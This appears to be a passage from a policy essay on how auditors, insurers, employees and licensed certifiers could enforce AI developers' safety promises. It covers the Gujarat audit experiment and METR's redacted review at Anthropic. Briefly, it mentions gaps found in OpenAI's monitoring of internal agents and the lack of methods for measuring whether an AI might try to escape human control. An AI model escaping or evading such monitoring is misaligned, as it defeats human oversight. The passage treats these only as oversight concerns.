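Environmental law offers a model that also limits the other problems. The Clean Water Act lets people harmed by illegal pollution sue the polluter, but they must give 60 days' notice and can't sue if the government is already pursuing the case diligently in court. Any penalty goes to the Treasury, and a successful plaintiff can recover legal costs but no damages. That removes most of the profit from opportunistic suits, though it means few people will sue without a campaign group's support.

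Congress or a state could apply this approach to the accord's auditor promise. A statute would define the audit, set a yearly deadline and let any business customer ask a court to order an audit that had not been done. A signatory that had not hired an auditor by the deadline would get 60 days' notice to find one before a customer could sue. Birch would get the same notice, because reading its policies would not count as an audit.

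## Auditors, insurers and employees as private enforcers

Somebody has to find a breach before a regulator, judge or customer can act on it. A court order to hire an auditor, for example, achieves little if the auditor never sees any test records. Auditors, insurers and employees often have the best chance of finding a breach, but each has a reason not to report it.

Suppose a safeguard that an AI company promised to maintain fails, and the company keeps its model in service. An auditor paid by the company may find out if it checks the safeguard. An insurer may find out if its application form asks about the safeguard and the company answers truthfully. Employees who work on the safeguard may know immediately, but the company could dismiss them for telling anyone.

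### The steps of a credible audit

An audit has six steps, and it can fail at any of them:

1. Somebody appoints the auditor and agrees the fee. An auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to please that person.
2. The two sides settle the scope, meaning which controls, models and months the auditor will examine. A narrow scope can leave out the one control that failed.
3. The company gives the auditor access to records, systems and staff. The auditor should note every refusal.
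4. The auditor compares what it finds with written criteria, such as a rule that two employees must approve any copying of model weights.
5. The auditor reports what it examined, what it left out and what it found, to readers who can do something about it.
6. Somebody checks months later that the company has fixed the problems.

The 2026 accord's December deadline covers only the first step. Desai, whose firm sells such audits, wants assessors to disclose any commercial relationships with a developer before they assess it, and to let independent reviewers check their work. She also distrusts evaluators who helped design the controls they are judging. She concedes that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers, but accountants have long worked under similar rules.

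Disclosure alone may not make an auditor honest. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for four more years. If an unfavourable report carries a 50% chance of losing the client, honesty costs the auditor $4 million on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of being discovered, lying is profitable on average unless discovery would cost the auditor at least $80 million. If the chance were 50%, a loss of just over $8 million would be enough to make lying unprofitable. Reformers can therefore raise the chance of discovery or stop developers from choosing their own auditors.

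### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studies environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to commission an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and sent the results to the state's pollution board.

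The researchers worked with the board for two years and randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid each auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians from independent agencies then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, these auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors.

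Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke). Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully only where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't have come from picking more honest people. Plants under the new rules cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

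This is strong evidence that auditors favor whoever hires them, because the researchers assigned the plants at random and measured them independently of the auditors. They tested random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together, so the results can't show how much each reform contributed. The auditors also had a numerical limit to test against, and they reported to a board that could shut a plant down.

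The accord's promise on auditors has none of these features. Each signatory picks and pays its own auditor, nobody repeats a sample of the tests, auditors earn no bonus for accuracy, and the report goes to directors instead of a regulator. The six companies could come closer to the Gujarat rules by paying into a common pool. An independent administrator would then assign auditors at random and pay a second team to rerun some of the tests. Few firms understand frontier models, so the draw might include only a handful, but it would still stop Birch from choosing its own consultancy.

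### What METR could and could not show at Anthropic

An auditor that the company doesn't pay is still not fully independent if the company controls its access. METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The study is the best recent example of what a frontier developer will let an outsider see, although it did not audit whether the company kept its promises.

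Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to examine its work. METR is funded by donations and takes no pay for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. One of them had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review that person's work.

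METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Readers can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers.

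The remaining evidence is much less conclusive. Using Anthropic's combined benchmark scores, METR estimates a rate 1.9 times the earlier one. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. A careful outsider with only these figures might conclude that little had changed.

Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Outsiders would need that kind of figure to judge a promise like OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power to safety.

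METR's access to private material revealed information that readers of public documents could not have found. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic added, in the private version of the same document, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

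METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models. Anthropic may have been about to announce this regardless of the review.

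Gyges (2026) asks in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

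The last point is the hardest to answer. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies, so access can influence an evaluator much as a fee does. But METR's record doesn't look like that of a captive auditor. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

British MPs have tried to see the missing evidence. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused them access on the company's behalf on 4 December, while accepting "that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons committee concerned, replied under the same title that day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He pointed out that a reason for not publishing something doesn't justify withholding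 it from a committee that will keep it confidential. In the United States, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

Politicians would struggle to judge the raw data, though. A second technical team with the same access could do what the Gujarat technicians did and test whether METR's conclusion holds up. Britain's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, would be an obvious choice. But each extra team is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents at METR that year. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, attackers probed its systems for internal data. METR believes no sensitive information was taken, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

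Better access would not give auditors all the criteria they need. An auditor can check whether two people approved the copying of a file, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR, worries that the science is not yet advanced enough to justify the way people talk about "auditing". If she is right, an auditor's verdict on that risk is closer to an expert opinion than to a measurement, so publishing the evidence is more important.

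Follow-up is also weak. After METR and another research group found gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live systems. METR has not verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny.

Anthropic has linked METR's continuing work to the accord. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as one to work with outside "auditors or evaluators" and announces that Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. On that reading, Anthropic has probably already kept its promise, and in a more demanding way than the promise required. But the update also names Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership that included training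 about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Readers of Accenture's findings should know about the partnership, though it doesn't prove that Accenture will be lenient with Anthropic.

### How insurance rewards precautions

Like an auditor, an insurer takes money from the company it examines, but it has to pay if a danger it overlooked leads to a claim. Its information comes from the company's insurance application and its own inspectors. It rarely publishes this information, though the company's customers can ask to see proof of insurance.

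Suppose a developer buys $500 million of cover and has a 2% chance each year of an accident that uses all of it. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and charges that plus its costs. If better testing halves that chance, the insurer can cut the premium by up to $5 million a year, so the developer has a reason to spend up to that much on testing. The insurer might also exclude accidents that follow a skipped test, which would leave the developer to bear the whole loss. Inspections let the insurer check that the developer does the testing.

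The discount reflects only the harm the insurer would pay for. If the same accident would do $10 billion of damage, halving its chance prevents $100 million of expected harm a year but still saves the developer at most $5 million.

Insurers already act as private enforcers in the American nuclear industry. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires them to belong to INPO, the industry's safety body, and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The operator of a badly run plant therefore pays more every year, even if the plant never has an accident. Federal law also requires operators to carry liability insurance and to contribute if another operator's reactor has a serious accident. But the same law caps the industry's total liability at roughly $16 billion, so neither insurers nor operators have to price in damage above that amount.

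No comparable law requires frontier developers to buy insurance, and many insurers would rather not sell it. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers remove generative AI claims from a business's general liability policy. W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, which it calls "absolute", for policies that protect directors and professionals.

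Other insurers see AI risk as a market. Armilla sells policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out when an AI tool performs much worse than it did at the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance for AI agents with a certification standard. Desai describes a new joint offering from AIUC and the professional body for American accountants that pairs a conventional examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents.

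These insurance products mainly suit businesses that use AI or build tools with it. Cover for the largest developers is small compared with the claims they could face. The Financial Times reported in *Insurers balk at multibillion-dollar claims faced by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one source put the figure far lower.

One reason insurers struggle to price a catastrophe is a lack of history. If five years pass without an AI disaster, an insurer with no other evidence could say with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance is below 45%. It would need about 3,000 years without a disaster to show that the chance is below one in a thousand.

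The other problem is that many customers may suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely get more than 130. But if all the businesses use the same model and one flaw causes every loss, it will probably pay nothing for decades and then owe $10 billion in one year. The average annual loss is the same in both cases, but the second case could bankrupt the insurer.

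An insurer could still strengthen the auditor promise by making cover depend on a yearly audit of whether safety controls worked. Birch would then have to commission that audit or go without the policy. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue might well choose to go without, so the requirement would probably work better on smaller developers.

### What employees can reveal

Employees know things that auditors and insurers wouldn't think to ask about. At Birch, one employee chose the consultancy and another knows that it never opened a test record. But Birch pays them both, often partly in shares that would lose value if this became public.

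In May 2024, Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who would not sign, had expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth by refusing. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back. It removed the terms from its exit papers and released most former employees from them.

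The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), six of them anonymously. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of AI's risks involved nothing illegal.

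The same gap affects anyone who wants to report a broken voluntary promise. California's SB 53 partly closes it. Since January 2026, a frontier developer may not punish or silence an employee for telling the state attorney general, federal officials or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and brief directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

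These protections cover only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales manager who knew that a claim about audits was false would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality. Neither law gives an employee a clear right to go to a newspaper.

Birch could limit its employees' protection under SB 53 by promising an audit in the accord but leaving it out of its published safety framework. An engineer who told the attorney general that the audit was a sham would be reporting a weak promise rather than a crime, and SB 53 would protect her only if she also reasonably believed it created a catastrophic danger. If Birch had included a proper audit in that framework, failing to carry it out would violate SB 53, and the act would also protect her for reporting the violation.

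Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would extend protection nationwide and to contractors. It would cover reports of serious dangers to public safety even where no law forbids the conduct, and would stop companies from making staff sign these rights away. Like the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

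Securities law already gives some employees a stronger incentive to report. If a tip leads the Securities and Exchange Commission to collect more than $1 million in penalties, the person who supplied it can receive 10% to 30% of the money. An employee who proved that Birch had lied to investors about its audit might earn millions of dollars. If the employee instead reported to the Federal Trade Commission that Birch had told hospitals the same lie, that agency would pay nothing.

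Whistleblowers can also be wrong or disclose too much. An engineer may see that her team skipped a test and not know that another team ran it, or she may reveal details that help an attacker. Letting employees report confidentially to someone with access to the rest of the records reduces both risks. An external auditor could take these reports if the contract let staff speak to the auditor without a manager present. Outsiders can at least ask whether such channels exist, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) did by including questions about whistleblowing policies in its survey of developers.

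### Licensed private regulators

Some reformers want to turn outside assessors into regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private firms to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire a licensed firm but could choose which one. The firms would write the detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete on price and method. The government would check the firms' results and could revoke their licences.

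Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to regulate AI directly. A private firm can pay skilled testers more than most agencies can, and it can revise a test within days of a new model's release. The Commerce Department, by contrast, never finished its reporting rule for developers.

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, adapted this idea but made certification optional. The attorney general would have licensed private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models. An early version of the bill would have given developers of certified models a safe harbour against lawsuits over injuries or property damage the models caused. The bill did not become law that year.

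The safe harbour gave developers a reason to volunteer, but it also gave them a reason to buy a certificate from anyone who would sell one. Suppose five licensed certifiers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. A developer who can keep asking until one agrees has a 67% chance of approval, compared with 20% for a developer who can ask only one. This calculation assumes every certifier is trying to do a good job, but some may find that lenience brings in more clients.

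Credit rating agencies show how competition between certifiers can lower standards. The company that issues a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened as a third agency, Fitch, took business from the two leaders, Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Where Fitch's share grew, the leaders' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. Rating bonds differs from certifying AI models, but the study is a serious warning for any scheme that relies on competition between certifiers to raise standards.

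Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would monitor results and withdraw the licences of lenient certifiers. That could work for frequent harms, such as errors in medical advice, because a bad certifier's clients would soon have visibly worse records. It would work poorly for catastrophes, because a lenient certifier and a strict one might both go ten years without a disaster. Officials, like insurers, would have trouble telling whether a clean record was due to safety or luck. They would have to judge the certifiers' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

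Legislators could make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient certifier by requiring them to disclose every certifier they had approached, including any that refused them. They could also assign certifiers at random, as researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. Developers would then lose the choice that Hadfield and Clark rely on to drive competition. Certifiers could still compete for licences, which the government would renew only if a second team repeated their tests and confirmed their findings.
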